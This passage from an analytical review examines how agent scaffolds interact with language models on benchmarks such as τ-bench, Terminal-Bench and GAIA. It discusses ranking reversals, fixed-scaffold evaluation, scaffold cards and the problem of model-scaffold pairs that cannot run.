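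A smaller experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran three models in the four scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of customer service. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 15 tasks once. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. These changes in ranking may be due to chance, because none of the paper's sign tests was significant and it estimates that the noise from single attempts is about as large as the differences.

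*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports a reversal that is harder to attribute to chance. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude beat GPT in the scaffold OpenHands but lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered predictions for a similar experiment, which tested five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web browsing and other tools, with three attempts at each question. The effect of the scaffold differed significantly between models in every part of the data.

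Interactions could become less of a problem if stronger models gained less from scaffolds. The negotiation benchmark *PieArena* (2026) supports this. Scaffolding raised ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth place to seventh on multi-issue negotiations but added little to the strongest models. Starace predicted the same pattern but found the opposite on the harder questions, where the most capable Anthropic model gained most from structured scaffolds.

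The pattern can also depend on how the evaluator counts success. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. When the pass mark for a task was 80 percent, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.73). This relation almost disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16). *MultiVerse* (2026) tested twelve models and found that those that did badly in a bare scaffold gained slightly more from a fuller one, but a bad result in the bare scaffold did not reliably predict which pairs would benefit.

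### A stable ranking of something else

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that rankings remain largely stable when scaffolds change, even though score predictions get worse. The study covers eight benchmarks, seven of them from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

To test whether a benchmark could use fewer tasks, Ndzomga set aside all the systems that used one scaffold, chose a subset of tasks based on the other systems' results, and checked whether the subset ranked the set-aside systems in the same order as the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks for each benchmark, the average rank correlation was 0.92, and 90 percent of pairs of systems were in the right order. The predicted scores explained only 65 percent of the variation in the actual scores.

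Ndzomga's explanation is that a change which shifts or stretches all the scores alters their values but not their order. For example, if a new scaffold makes the chosen tasks easier for every model that uses it, predictions based on older scaffolds will be too high for all of them, but the best model will still rank first.

This finding is compatible with frequent reversals among models, because the study never compares a model's rank in one scaffold with its rank in another. Each system keeps its own scaffold on both the subset and the full benchmark. Ndzomga reports a rank correlation above 0.90 for unfamiliar scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, where *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates an agreement of only 0.151 between scaffolds about the models. A short version of that benchmark can rank systems well even if the ranking reveals little about the models inside them. The correlation is also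 somewhat higher than it would be with separate tasks, because the subset is part of the full benchmark.

### Fixing the scaffold or ranking the systems

Supporters of a fixed scaffold want an easy way to keep scaffold differences from confusing model comparisons. Every model gets the same tools, step limit and error messages, so the scaffold's general effect cancels. Any laboratory can repeat the test, and adding a new model to the ranking takes only one set of runs. Zhang and colleagues report that the research organisation Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for this purpose.

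Zhang and colleagues accept a fixed scaffold if the evaluator discloses it. They propose a card that describes the scaffold under seven headings, including its tools, context handling, retry rules and checks on the model's work. Readers can then see that model A beat model B in this particular scaffold, without having to assume that the result holds in others. Zhang and colleagues also accept experiments that vary the scaffold by crossing at least two models with two scaffolds.

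The other version of this position ranks complete systems and makes no claim about the models alone. Someone who buys a coding agent gets the model and the scaffold together, and so benefits from a good fit between them. The leaderboard data also support a ranking of systems much better than a ranking of models. Liu and colleagues advise an organisation that already has a scaffold to test the candidate models in it instead of relying on an external ranking.

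The main objection to a fixed scaffold is that it may favor one developer's models. In Starace's experiment, a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater beat a simpler one on the harder questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. Neither scaffold would have been a neutral standard, because the first would have helped Anthropic's models and the second would have withheld an advantage that only they could use.

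Letting each developer use its own scaffold doesn't guarantee that every model performs at its best. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude Code was Claude's best scaffold on two benchmarks but trailed OpenHands on the third, and OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. For most of the models, the best scaffold changed between benchmarks.

A fixed scaffold can also hide differences between models by doing part of the task for them. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* describes a data-collection test whose standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. On one task, seven models using this scaffold submitted identical data and scored 1.000. When the models had to do these steps themselves, four still scored 1.000, but GPT-4o scored 0.400, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero. The tied scores were correct for the models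 combined with the scaffold, but they did not show that the models were equally capable.

The variance estimates from *Agent Evaluation Reliability* give a rough idea of how often models are misranked when they are tested with only one scaffold. Suppose the goal is to rank models by their average ability over many scaffolds on one benchmark, with enough tasks to make other errors negligible. Testing with one scaffold would put about 19 percent of pairs of models in the wrong order. Two scaffolds would lower this to about 15 percent, and four to about 11 percent. Errors would be more frequent among models of similar strength, which are usually the ones a developer has to choose between.

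*Harness-Bench* compares picking the one scaffold that works best across all the models with picking the best scaffold for each model. It chooses the scaffolds on some tasks and tests them on others, which guards against lucky choices, as with tuned prompts. An evaluator who lets developers choose their scaffolds should also give each developer the same number of attempts.

### Pairs that cannot run

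If every model runs equally often in every scaffold, the model-by-scaffold interactions average out over those scaffolds. This requires every model to work in every scaffold, but some developers build a scaffold mainly for their own models, and some models lack a necessary ability. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that scaffolds could reverse model rankings, but it couldn't test two DeepSeek models on two of its benchmarks because those models can't process images. Not every missing pair is technically impossible, since the same study ran models from MiniMax and Kimi in OpenAI's Codex. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark.

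Statisticians can still compare models that share no scaffold if other models connect them. If models A and C both ran in one scaffold, and C and B both ran in another, A's lead over C plus C's lead over B estimates A's lead over B. But this works only if each lead would be the same in both scaffolds, which isn't true when models and scaffolds interact.

The coding experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how wrong such an estimate can be. Suppose GLM-5.1 could not run in the full scaffold. It trails the average of the other two models by 1 point in the minimal scaffold and 2.25 points in the improved one, a mean gap of 1.625 points. The other two average 62 in the full scaffold, so the additive formula predicts 62 − 1.625 = 60.4 for GLM-5.1, just below Kimi K2.6. Its actual score was 65.5, the highest in the table. With the predicted score, GLM-5.1 would rank last on average across the three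 scaffolds, but it actually ranked second.

The evaluator can leave the gap unfilled and compare only a set of models and scaffolds in which every model runs with every scaffold. *When Agents Fail* did this when it analyzed interactions in task completion rates, which left three models.
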